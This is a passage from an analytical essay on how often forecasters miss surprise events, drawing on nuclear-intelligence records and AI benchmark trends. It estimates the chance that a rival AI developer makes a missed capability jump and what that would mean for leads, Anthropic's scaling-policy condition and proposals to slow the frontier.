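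Gat accepts the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as an exception to the pattern. American intelligence announced it days ahead and gave a date only two days too early. Ukrainian leaders and the French and German governments doubted the warning. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) reports that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to make a difficult journey out by land. Washington therefore predicted the invasion while the other three governments apparently missed it, so a claim that surprise "succeeded" has to specify who was surprised.

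Barnea gives other examples of successful warnings. About a year before the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, Mossad told Israel's leaders that he would, in time for Israel to stockpile oil. His fall surprised the United States. Such cases show that a narrow choice of events can leave out many successes, though they don't refute Gat, whose claim covers only attacks that open a war.

### Forecasts that came true

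Most collections of cases start from failures. Burkett's *Constructing Cassandra*, a review for the CIA of two books on the subject, describes a growing number of works that dissect intelligence failures. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of one of those books, Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, repeats an old saying among intelligence officers that every event is either an operational success or an intelligence failure. If people assign credit that way, a correct forecast will rarely be recorded as one. Ikani adds that successes are less visible than failures and often stay classified.

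Official inquiries have the same bias. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that Congress mostly holds hearings when intelligence fails. It held hearings in 2011 after the Arab Spring, uprisings whose extent surprised most people, including the leaders of the countries involved. Intelligence agencies might have correctly anticipated many other developments in the region, but they had no systematic record to show it.

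All of this makes the share of events missed look too high. Studying successes as well, as Dahl does, helps to explain why some warnings work, but it doesn't produce a rate. A researcher who selects ten failures and ten successes will get a 50% failure rate whatever the true rate is. Researchers can avoid this bias by collecting forecasts, or a list of events, without regard to how the forecasts turned out. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, for example, Friedman surveyed security officials using questions set beforehand and scored all the answers.

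Defenders of forecasters can choose their evidence too. In August 1969 Senator Thomas Dodd listed failures of American intelligence in a speech, and Smith responded with a list of better forecasts. Dodd said that the agencies had no advance information about Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Smith answered that in March 1957 they had estimated that the Soviets could launch a satellite by the end of the year, and the launch came in October. He also claimed that estimates had mentioned every important new Soviet weapons system of the past 15 to 20 years before it appeared.

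That is a generous standard, since many of those estimates said only that the Soviets could have a weapon by some date. For example, days after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test in August 1953, American analysts who didn't yet know about it wrote that a test might occur at any time. Smith himself accepted that critics could compile a long list of errors or of correct judgements, depending on whether they were hostile or friendly.

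The best-known AI cases, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, have the same weakness. They became famous because they surprised people, so the share of famous cases that were misses is weak evidence of how often forecasters miss. Researchers could instead list every model released by a fixed set of companies over two years and look for earlier forecasts of each one's score. Most of those releases would probably be unremarkable, and including them would keep surprising releases from being overrepresented.

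AI Impacts' count of technological jumps has a similar bias, because its staff chose trends that seemed likely to contain them.

### What hindsight does to a forecast

Before an attack, analysts receive thousands of signals, most of them misleading or irrelevant. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in her study of Pearl Harbor that people can separate the useful signals from the noise only afterwards. Dahl notes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* that warnings were available before most successful surprise attacks. But there were presumably also warnings of many attacks that never came. Armies also gather at borders to pressure a neighbour, to exercise or to defend themselves. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, American officials thought the Iraqi troops near the border were there to apply pressure.

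Hindsight makes a miss look easier to avoid than it was. If a rival AI company bought large numbers of chips before its last jump, a reviewer should also count how often companies made such purchases and no jump followed.

Hindsight can also change what people think the forecast was. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy later wrote that it had ruled this out "without reservation". Smith says the estimate discussed the possibility at some length and never even stated that the Soviets would "probably" not do it, although it left readers with that impression. The estimate was a miss under either reading, but Kennedy's version makes it look more confident. Forecasters may make the opposite mistake and remember having been less confident than they were.

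The remedy is to score the original document. If it contains no percentages, several readers can each convert its wording into a number and average the results, a method that Friedman and Zeckhauser describe. The method would work best if the readers didn't know what had happened.

### Events nobody discovered and forecasts nobody can score

If a rival makes a jump and never reveals it, reviewers score forecasts of "no jump" as correct, and misses look rarer than they are. If Argentina had never announced its secret enrichment plant, historians might still describe the assessments that overlooked it as accurate. Reviewers can't count undiscovered jumps, but they can rescore old forecasts as archives open or companies disclose when they first had a model. Until then, the published miss rate is a minimum as far as hidden jumps are concerned.

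Most counts also leave out vague forecasts. Miller had to drop 54 of them, about a fifth of his total, and his online appendix shows that the share ranged from 15% in the 1966 estimate to 26% in the 1964 one. Mandel and Barnes, whose study Friedman and Zeckhauser cite, could score only 1,943 of 2,897 forecasts, or 67%.

Leaving out vague forecasts could push the measured accuracy rate either way. Analysts may write vaguely when they are unsure, so the remaining forecasts are easier than average and make them look too accurate. They may also write vaguely when an answer seems too obvious to spell out, which would have the opposite effect. The simplest safeguard is to calculate both extremes. Miller found 78% of the usable judgements correct. Counting all 54 vague ones as wrong would lower that figure to 62%, and counting them all as right would raise it to 83%.

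### Warnings that prevent the event

Ikani quotes an earlier author's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because a good warning gives leaders time to stop the threat. Such a warning is recorded as a false alarm instead of a hit, and this bias makes forecasters seem both more alarmist and more likely to miss events than they are.

The invented forecasters from earlier judged 100 possible jumps and had 4 hits, 6 misses, 6 false alarms and 84 correct rejections. If three of the false alarms were sound warnings that led someone to prevent the jump, and we count them as hits, the share of events missed falls from 60% to 46%, and the share of "yes" forecasts that proved wrong falls from 60% to 30%. The share of "no" forecasts that proved wrong stays at about 7%, because a "no" forecast gives no warning to act on.

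AI developers could make a forecast wrong by responding to it. A company that hears a rival is about to take the lead might release a stronger model early, and the rival would then never lead. Forecasters could use this excuse for almost any failed prediction, so a reviewer should accept it only with evidence that the rival was on course to lead and that someone's response changed the result. The safest approach is to list separately the warnings that people acted on and to calculate error rates with and without them.

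### How much hidden forecasts can change the rate

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agency makes 400 forecasts, each saying that a rival will not make a capability jump in the next year. Historians know of 20 famous surprises, each of which proved one of those forecasts wrong. The agency has published some of the forecasts, including those 20, and keeps the rest secret. If it has published *m* forecasts and a share *h* of the hidden ones were also wrong, the true miss rate is

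(20 + *h*(400 − *m*)) / 400

The table shows the share of "no" forecasts that proved wrong. The second column gives the rate calculated from the published forecasts alone, and the other columns give the true rate for different values of *h*.

| Forecasts published | Apparent miss rate | True rate if no hidden forecasts were wrong | If 5% were wrong | If 10% were wrong | If 20% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
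| 20 | 100% | 5% | 9.8% | 14.5% | 24% |
| 100 | 20% | 5% | 8.8% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 200 | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 15% |
| 300 | 6.7% | 5% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 400 | 5% | 5% | – | – | – |

An observer who saw only the famous surprises would conclude that the agency was always wrong. With 100 forecasts published, the apparent miss rate is 20%, but under these assumptions the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. It could exceed 20% if the agency were hiding its worst forecasts.

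The most realistic column depends on why the forecasts are secret. If inquiries forced the agency to publish its failures, the hidden forecasts are probably better than the published ones, and the true rate is towards the left of the table. If the agency chose what to publish, it may have held back embarrassing errors that never became famous. Some apparent successes could also be misses because the rival's jump is still secret. Every four such cases would add one percentage point to the rate.

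A random sample of the unpublished forecasts would narrow the range of possible miss rates considerably. Suppose an agency has published 100 forecasts, 20 of them misses, and lets a researcher check a random 50 of the 300 it has not published. If two of the 50 were misses, or 4%, the estimate would be about 12 misses among all 300 and an overall miss rate of about 8%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval would still run from about 5% to 15%, but the agency would have to show the researcher only a sixth of its unpublished forecasts.

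The share of jumps that the agency missed also depends on how many it predicted, so it can't be calculated even from the complete set of 400. With 20 misses, the share is 80% if the agency correctly predicted five other jumps, but 25% if it predicted 60.

### The case for scoring every estimate

Friedman and Zeckhauser think intelligence agencies should score their estimates routinely instead of waiting for historians to do it. When analysts submitted a report, they would record its main judgements in a database, with a probability for each, and someone would mark the outcome when the deadline arrived. Analysts who prefer words could keep using them. American intelligence has a standard scale of seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certain". If the terms are evenly spaced, "likely" means about 65%, which is close to the 69% that people take it to mean on average, according to a review of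 20 studies.

They expect the database to have several benefits. An analyst who got one big question wrong could prove that they were usually right. Managers could find out whether an agency's long review process makes estimates more accurate, which nobody knows. Congress could look at patterns instead of the latest failure. The database would also show whether analysts had considered an event before it happened, even if they thought it unlikely. That would separate jumps that forecasters underrated from jumps they never considered.

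The best-known objection came much earlier, from inside the CIA. Smith tried to calculate a score for the agency's estimates and decided it was impossible, partly because nobody could check many of the judgements. For instance, analysts might report that a foreign leader was in serious trouble and, if nothing came of it, never learn whether he had been. Or they might predict how other countries would respond to an action that the United States then never took.

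He also doubted that a good score would mean much. Even if 95% of the judgements were right, he wrote, most were too easy to take pride in. And the number of correct details might not show whether a paper gave readers a sound or misleading overall picture.

Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that some estimates, such as those about leaders' mindsets, can rarely be verified, but they note that hospitals record survival rates even though they can't easily measure every aspect of care. They also say that four people, each checking one judgement a day, would keep up with Smith's 25,000 judgements over nearly 20 years. Counting only working days, it would take five or six people, which is still a small team for an intelligence agency.

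They are right that scoring is possible, as Miller's study and that of Mandel and Barnes confirm. But Smith's point about easy questions still matters. Someone who gives the correct odds for every coin toss gets an average Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while someone who does the same for whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace gets about 0.07, though neither is more skilled. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest having independent raters judge beforehand how predictable each question is, and weighting the scores accordingly.

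No weighting can correct for judgements that nobody can check. If analysts are worse at judging intentions than capabilities, and intentions are harder to verify, the scored judgements will be more accurate than the full record.

### Questions to ask about a published rate

Before relying on a claim about how often rivals surprise forecasters, a reader should ask:

- Is it a share of events, of "no" forecasts or of all forecasts, and how long a period did each forecast cover?
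- Did whoever chose the cases already know how they had turned out?
- Who was surprised, and does a dated document record what they had forecast?
- How many forecasts were too vague or too secret to include, and what would the rate be if they had all been wrong, or all right?
- Could the rival have made a jump that outsiders still don't know about?
- How does the count treat warnings that people acted on, and plans that the rival dropped?
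- Would someone who always answered "no" have scored as well?

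## Turning the counts into a probability

A government or company watching a competitor wants to know something like "Within a year, will this rival release a model at least six months ahead of its measured trend?" People can only settle that later if they agree on the trend first. The best ECI score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so for a rival improving at that pace, six months ahead means 7 points above its trend line. Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the line for leading models, so it would have narrowly missed that threshold. Models the rival never releases don't count.

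No existing record covers exactly this event, so estimating its probability requires turning each record of similar events into a rate and then adjusting for how those events differ from this one.

### Yes-or-no records

The simplest estimate of a miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of forecasts. This works badly for short records. A forecaster who has been right five times out of five would get a miss rate of zero, which nobody should believe. Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, instead puts the chance of a miss on the next forecast at

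(*S* + 1) / (*T* + 2)

where *S* is the number of misses in *T* forecasts. For five correct forecasts out of five, it gives 1/7, or 14%. It hardly changes the result for a long record. Miller's analysts had 17 misses in 116 "no" forecasts, which is 14.7% by simple division and 15.3% by Laplace's rule.

The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any data, that every miss rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This is the same as adding one imaginary miss and one imaginary correct forecast to the record. The beta-binomial estimate allows other starting points. With *a* imaginary misses and *b* imaginary correct forecasts, the chance of a miss becomes

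(*a* + *S*) / (*a* + *b* + *T*)

and the uncertainty about the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *S* and *b* + *T* − *S*.

Laplace's starting point is often unreasonable for rare events because it gives them a 50% chance on the first trial. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AI that could do virtually any mental task as well as a person. The rule implied a 91% chance of success within the first ten years of research, starting from 1956. He recommends choosing the first-trial probability from comparable cases, then deciding separately how much evidence that probability should count as. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes the same remedy for estimating the chance of nuclear war.

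Suppose a forecaster thinks, from other evidence, that a rival has a 10% chance of a jump each year, and treats this as equivalent to having seen one jump in ten years. After five observed years without a jump, the estimate falls to one jump in 15 years, or about 7%. Laplace's rule would give 14% for the same five years.

A single figure also needs a range. Many people calculate a 95% range as *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of forecasts, but this range is too narrow for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the method on simulated benchmark results and found that, with 100 questions, its 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the beta distribution or Wilson's formula, an older method that performed about as well.

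The superforecasters' record from the 2022 tournament shows the difference clearly. They had three strong misses on four AI results. The usual formula gives a range of 33% to 117%, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%. The beta distribution gives 28% to 95%, which is possible but too wide to be very informative.

### Events spread over time

Laplace's rule needs a number of trials, but it isn't clear what counts as a trial when events can happen at any time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, describe a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. With the same evidence, the rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade if each decade is one trial, and 48% if each year is one trial. The answer approaches 50% as the trials get shorter.

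A Poisson model avoids trials by assuming that events arrive at a constant average rate. If *S* events happened in *T* years, the simplest estimate of the rate is *S*/*T* a year, and the chance of at least one event in the next *t* years is

1 − e^(−*St*/*T*)

This again gives zero if nothing has happened yet. Sevilla and Erdil average over all the rates that the record allows and add one imaginary event, which gives

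1 − (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1)

The window, the period over which someone counts events, can affect the probability more than the formula does. The press treated two Chinese releases as shocks, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The table gives the chance of another such shock within a year.

| Window | Length in years | Events counted | Simple Poisson estimate | Sevilla and Erdil's formula |
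|---|---|---|---|---|
| From R1 to K3 | 1.5 | 2 | 74% | 78% |
| From R1 to December 2026, leaving out R1 | 1.94 | 1 | 40% | 56% |
| November 2022 to December 2026 | 4.08 | 2 | 39% | 48% |
| January 2020 to December 2026 | 7 | 2 | 25% | 33% |

The 74% is too high because its window begins and ends with a shock. If a bus came every 18 months, someone who measured from one bus to the next and counted both would get double the true rate. The window also leaves out the quiet periods before R1 and after K3. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the first event whenever the window starts with it, since an event that was certain to be in the window is no evidence of how often such events happen. Doing this and extending the window to December 2026 lowers the simple estimate to 40%.

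The 39% comes from a window that starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, an event unrelated to when Chinese companies would succeed. It is the better estimate, but the starting date is still a judgement. If a Chinese company could have caused such a shock in 2020, the longer window is appropriate and gives 25%. The figure would be above 39% if none could have done so before 2024.

Forecasters also differ over how to treat uncertainty about the rate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative uses Laplace's rule to estimate a daily chance, then projects it over the days remaining. For the window from November 2022, this gives about 52% for the next year. That is higher than Sevilla and Erdil's 48% because RAND's method uses one best estimate of the rate instead of averaging over the possible rates.

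All these figures are about press reactions. Neither R1 nor K3 was a recorded miss, so a count of forecasters' proven misses on Chinese releases would be zero over the same 4.08 years. The simple Poisson estimate would then be 0%, and Sevilla and Erdil's would be 20%, all of it from the imaginary event their method adds.

### When forecasts fail together

The formulas above treat each forecast as separate evidence, but Miller's analysts often judged the same country several times, so their forecasts were not independent.

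Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble one another. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, describe the standard correction, called the design effect:

1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*

Here *n* is the number of observations in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. *ρ* is 0 if the observations are independent and 1 if all the observations in a group have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

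Miller's 116 "no" forecasts cover up to 35 countries or groupings, or about 3.3 each. If forecasts about the same country or grouping have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.2, so the 116 forecasts carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. The usual 95% range then widens from 8–21% to 5–24%.

Even this is too narrow, because the groups are very unequal. *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* lists 20 judgements each for West Germany and Japan but only one each for nine other countries. Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the average group size in such cases underestimates the design effect. The usual remedy is to replace *n* with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total, which gives large groups more weight. The appendix doesn't split each country's judgements into "yes" and "no", but if the "no" forecasts were spread across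 countries like the rest, the adjusted group size would be about 6.8. The next table uses that figure.

| Correlation within countries | Equivalent independent forecasts | Usual 95% range | Wilson's 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 8% to 21% | 9% to 22% |
| 0.2 | 54 | 5% to 24% | 8% to 26% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2% to 27% | 6% to 31% |
| 1 | 17 | −2% to 31% | 5% to 38% |

Wilson's ranges are the safer ones with so few independent forecasts. The best estimate is still about 15% in every row.

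A correlation of 0.5 may be too pessimistic. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most measured correlations fall between 0 and 0.20. In the country results in Miller's appendix, accuracy differed between countries no more than chance would produce, which implies a correlation of about zero. But those results mix "yes" and "no" forecasts from periods with very different accuracy. The correlation is probably higher among "no" forecasts alone, because repeated "no" forecasts about a country that did want the bomb would all have been wrong.

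Dependence is a bigger problem for AI forecasts such as the four in the 2022 tournament, which all depended on progress in language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a group of perfectly correlated benchmark scores as a single observation. If the tournament results were that closely linked, the superforecasters' three strong misses would count as one, and the beta range for their rate of strong misses would run from 16% to 99%.

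Large surveys can also look more informative than they are. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, 557 of 684 ranges on five benchmarks contained the actual result. If all 684 were independent, the uncertainty interval for the share of such ranges that contain the result would be about 78% to 84%. But each benchmark had only one result, so forecasts for the same benchmark could be right or wrong together. If the benchmarks had equal numbers of forecasts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each, the 684 ranges would give about as much information as 47 independent ones, and the interval would be roughly 70% to 93%. Narrowing it much would take more benchmarks or more years, because adding respondents would barely help.

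### Adjusting for the size of the jump and the time allowed

Small jumps are more common than large ones, so forecasters have to adjust a rate for one size before using it for another. When there are few large events, researchers can fit a curve to the smaller ones and extend it. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) uses this approach to estimate the chance of at least one attack since 1968 as deadly as those of 11 September 2001. It fits several curves to the deadlier attacks and repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. The estimate was 11% to 35%, so such an attack was not extremely unlikely, but the range is wide.

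The ECI record has far fewer large events. Among the 17 steps to a new best score, about half exceeded 2 points and two exceeded 5. Two common curves fit both facts. An exponential curve, whose tail shrinks quickly, gives a 1% chance that a given new record will beat the old one by 10 points or more, while a power law, whose tail shrinks more slowly, gives 4%. Seventeen steps are too few to show which curve is right, so an estimate for very large jumps is uncertain by at least a factor of four.

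AI Impacts' historical jumps would be an even worse guide to the size of future jumps. Of its 15 clear jumps worth at least ten years of progress, ten were worth at least a century. If these cases were representative, jumps of at least a century would be only a third less common than jumps of at least ten years. Biased selection of cases is a more likely explanation for the high share of very large jumps.

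Converting a probability from one time period to another is easier if the chance is the same every year. A yearly chance *p* then becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t* over *t* years, so a 10% chance over one year is 2.6% over three months and 27% over three years. By the same formula, Miller's 15%, which mostly applies to ten-year forecasts, is about 1.6% a year.

Compounding a one-year probability overstates the chance over longer periods if the rate itself is uncertain. Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of another Chinese shock within a year at 48%. Simple compounding would raise that to 73% over two years, but their formula gives 70%, because a first year without a shock would be evidence that the rate is low.

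Calendar time may also be the wrong unit. Davidson estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at 4% when he treated each year as a trial, 8% when he counted trials by the amount of research work, and 15% when he counted them by computing power. The last two estimates were higher because research work and computing power were growing quickly. For a rival's next jump, the number of models it releases may be a better unit than the number of years, because each release is another chance to beat its trend.

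### Combining reference classes that disagree

The reference classes seem to conflict, with rates from 0.1% a year for historical technologies to 39% for Chinese shocks. Much of this gap comes from counting different events, so each rate should be converted to the same event before averaging.

Estimating the chance that a particular Chinese company will cause a shock requires counting all the companies that could have caused one. If six could have done so throughout the period, there were two shocks in about 24 company-years, which gives each company about an 8% chance in the next year. It would be wrong to give DeepSeek a 22% chance based on its own record of one shock in 4.08 years, because it stands out only for having already caused one.

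A similar calculation works for the leading American developers. If five companies were in contention from March 2023 to December 2026, that makes about 19 company-years. OpenAI's o1 was more than six months ahead of two of the four trend lines used earlier. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 10% if o1 counts as a jump and 5% if it doesn't. Counting Fable 5.2 as well, although it was only about five months ahead, would give 14%.

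Ordinary scatter around the trend gives another estimate. Epoch AI's trend line implies that about 5% of new records at the time of Fable 5.2 should have been 6 or more points above the line. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about 2.8% should be at least 7 points above it. A company with four independent releases in a year would then have about an 11% chance of passing the test at least once.

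| Reference class | What the original rate measures | Chance for one named company in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' historical trends | Jumps worth at least a century | Too different to convert |
| Miller's "no" forecasts | Nuclear intentions, mostly over ten years | 1.6% |
| Chinese shocks | Press reactions to any Chinese company | 8% |
| Jumps on the ECI | Leading companies, compared with the frontier trend | 5% to 14% |
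| Scatter around the ECI trend | New records far above the line | 11% |

These figures are much closer together. Davidson suggests weighting each class by its relevance, though he accepts that the weights are subjective. The last two classes deserve the most weight here because they measure AI capabilities. If they get 40% each, the ECI jumps get 10%, and Chinese shocks and Miller's forecasts get 5% each, the average is about 9%. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the ECI classes to Miller's forecasts lowers the average only to 8%. But the ECI classes draw on the same index, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The count of jumps also leaves out companies that beat their own trend without taking the lead, as DeepSeek may have done with R1.

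Forecasters should update the weights as evidence arrives, multiplying each class's weight by the probability it implied for what happened, then scaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one class implies a 10% yearly chance of a jump, another implies 40%, and a forecaster weights them equally. The combined estimate is 25%. After two years without a jump, the first class has 69% of the weight and the estimate falls to 19%. If a jump had come in the first year instead, the second class would have had 80% of the weight and the estimate would have risen to 34%.

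### Testing the method on past years

A forecaster can test a method by going back to an earlier date, using only the data available then, and scoring the forecast against what followed. For Chinese shocks, Sevilla and Erdil's formula with a window starting in November 2022 would have given these forecasts:

| Forecast made at the end of | Shocks so far | Chance of a shock in the next year | Did one happen? | Brier score |
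|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 48% | No | 0.23 |
| 2024 | 0 | 32% | Yes, R1 | 0.46 |
| 2025 | 1 | 43% | Yes, K3 | 0.32 |

The average Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The simple Poisson estimate scores even worse, at 0.51, because it would have given R1 no chance. Three years are too few to reject either method. The test also isn't fully fair, because nobody was counting "Chinese shocks" in 2023; people invented that category after seeing R1.

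Miller's data allow a larger test. In 1957 and 1958, four of 11 "no" forecasts were wrong, so Laplace's rule would have predicted that 38% of later ones would be wrong, with a 95% range of 15% to 65%. From 1960 to 1966, only 13 of 105 were wrong, or 12%, which is about a third of the predicted rate and just outside the range. The rule assumes a constant failure rate, so it did not account for the analysts' improvement and would not account for a rival finding a faster way to develop models.

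A fair test for AI would need trend lines fitted without later models, and archived editions of the index, because Epoch AI has revised old scores. The forecaster should also write down the definition of a jump and the list of companies before looking at the results. Otherwise they could easily keep adjusting the window until the method appears to work.

### The chance for a named rival

For a rival improving at about 14 points a year, a reasonable estimate of the probability is around 10%, and plausibly 5% to 15%. That range reflects different ways of counting and is not a statistical 95% interval.

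The probability depends most on the rival's earlier pace. If its trend has been rising by 6 points a year, six months of progress is 3 points. With the same scatter and four releases, the chance of beating the trend by that much is about 60%. If the trend has been rising by 20 points a year, the rival must beat it by 10 points, and the chance falls to about 1%.

The chance of a missed jump depends on the share of jumps that forecasters predict. If they give every rival a 10% chance of a jump every year, they will miss every jump, so the yearly chance of a missed jump for each rival is also 10%. If they missed only 23% of jumps, the share of events that Miller's analysts missed, that chance would be about 2%.

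| Event within the next year | Estimated chance | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|
| The press treats a Chinese release as a shock | 25% to 56% | When the window starts |
| Any leading developer gets at least six months ahead of the frontier trend | 21% to 38% | Whether o1 was a jump of that size |
| A named rival gets at least six months ahead of its own trend, if that trend is 14 points a year | 5% to 15% | The rival's earlier pace |
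| The same rival does so after forecasters gave it less than 50% | 1% to 15% | How many jumps forecasters can see coming |

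## Using the probability to judge a lead over a rival

Published leads are usually a single number, such as seven months. A planner who allows for a missed jump has a range of possible leads instead, each with its own probability. In months, the calculation is

true lead = measured lead − (rival's release lag − own release lag) − size of any missed jump

The American lead over China has averaged seven months by Epoch AI's measure. This example assumes that both sides wait equally long before releasing a model, and that there is a 10% chance of a missed Chinese jump in the coming year. It also assumes that such a jump would shorten the lead by three to six months, with every size in that range equally likely. The lead then has a 90% chance of being seven months and a 10% chance of being between one and four. Reporting only the average, 6.6 months, would leave out the small chance of a much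 shorter lead.

Suppose American companies are considering a slowdown that would set them back three months. China would pull ahead if the true American lead were under three months, which requires a missed jump of more than four months. Two-thirds of the possible jumps are that large, so the chance that China would pull ahead is about 7%.

### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

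| Assumption changed | Lead without a jump | Average lead | Chance that the lead is under three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 6.6 months | 7% |
| Measured lead of four months | 4 months | 3.6 months | 10% |
| Measured lead of nine months | 9 months | 8.6 months | 0% |
| American release lag two months longer | 9 months | 8.6 months | 0% |
| Chinese release lag two months longer | 5 months | 4.6 months | 10% |
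| 1% chance of a missed jump | 7 months | 7.0 months | under 1% |
| 50% chance of a missed jump | 7 months | 4.8 months | 33% |

A planner who wants to know the most likely lead should work on better measurements, because the measured lead has the largest effect on the average lead. One who fears being overtaken should work on better estimates of the chance of a missed jump, which has by far the largest effect on that risk.

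The release lag can lengthen or shorten a lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. The author calls this a personal estimate. Assuming equal lags is more cautious.

The 50% row may be realistic for small jumps. The earlier estimate of about 10% was for jumps of at least six months, and smaller jumps are more common. Three months of progress is 3.5 points on the ECI. The same calculation from scatter around the trend gives a company with four releases a year about an even chance of beating its trend by that much at least once. But the gap in Epoch AI's record never fell below four months between 2023 and the end of 2025, so a 33% chance of a lead under three months is probably too high, at least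 for released models. The calculation also ignores the chance that a rival falls behind its own trend, which would lengthen the lead.

Stealing a model could gain a rival far more than six months. Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by copying models or research secrets, and that American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. Anyone who takes this risk seriously should give theft a separate probability, because a forecast based on the rival's past scores will not include it.

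### Updating on a warning

If analysts warn that a rival is about to jump, the probability should rise, but by how much depends on how often they give such warnings when nothing happens. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*A*)

where *p* is the probability before the warning, *H* is the share of real jumps that analysts warn about, and *A* is the share of cases without a jump in which they also give a warning.

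Both rates come from Miller's nuclear data. His analysts said "yes" in 57 of the 74 cases where the event happened, so *H* is 77%. They also said "yes" in 26 of the 125 cases where it did not, so *A* is 21%. In 1,000 cases, each with a 10% chance of a jump, analysts with these rates would give 77 correct warnings and 189 false ones, so a warning raises the probability from 10% to 29%. They would give 734 all-clears, of which 23 would be wrong, so an all-clear lowers the probability to 3%. In the example above, the chance that the lead is under three months becomes 19% after a warning and 2% after an all-clear.

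The same warning would have meant very different things in different years:

| Period | Real events that drew a "yes" | Other cases that drew a "yes" | 10% becomes, after a warning | 10% becomes, after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 78% | 72% | 11% | 8% |
| 1960–66 | 77% | 8% | 52% | 3% |

In the 1950s, analysts said "yes" so often that a warning told their readers almost nothing.

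A second warning with the same error rates would raise the probability from 29% to 60%, but only if it came from separate evidence. For example, ten newspaper reports of the same benchmark result count as one warning.

These rates may not carry over to AI. Miller's analysts judged intentions, usually over ten years, and the answer was yes in 37% of cases. If real jumps are rarer than that, analysts who say "yes" only when they put the probability above 50% will say it less often, which lowers both rates. AI companies also advertise their progress, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, whereas governments seeking a bomb mostly hid theirs. False alarms could therefore be much more common in AI. If half of the cases without a jump drew a warning, a warning would raise a 10% probability of a jump to only 15%. Independent testers can correct a false alarm about a released model within weeks, but not a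 rumour about an unreleased one.

### Anthropic's condition about a significant lead

At least one company's safety policy depends partly on this kind of judgement. Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and has revised it several times since. Some of the promises in the policy now depend on competitors.

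Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, covers the case where Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

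GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains why Anthropic changed its policy. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since admitting it could have forced a costly pause.

The commitment doesn't define a significant lead in months or give the probability that would count as clear evidence. It also covers every competitor, including OpenAI and Google. The median leader on the ECI keeps first place for only about seven weeks, and a missed jump of three months would be larger than a lead of that length. The condition will probably seldom apply unless one company pulls much further ahead than any has recently.

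Under this commitment, doubt about rivals can also only make delay less likely. The possibility that a rival has a hidden model can stop the commitment from taking effect, and a rival's exaggerated claim could end a delay that had already begun. Anthropic itself judges whether the condition holds and has a commercial interest in the answer. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know. However, it also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

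### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Dario Amodei applies similar reasoning to whole countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, then having democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, then attempting global coordination. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

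Amodei believes that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a seven-month lead, also his figure, would allow only about half of a one-year delay. For a longer delay, democracies would have to widen their lead or persuade China to slow down as well, and he argues for trying both.

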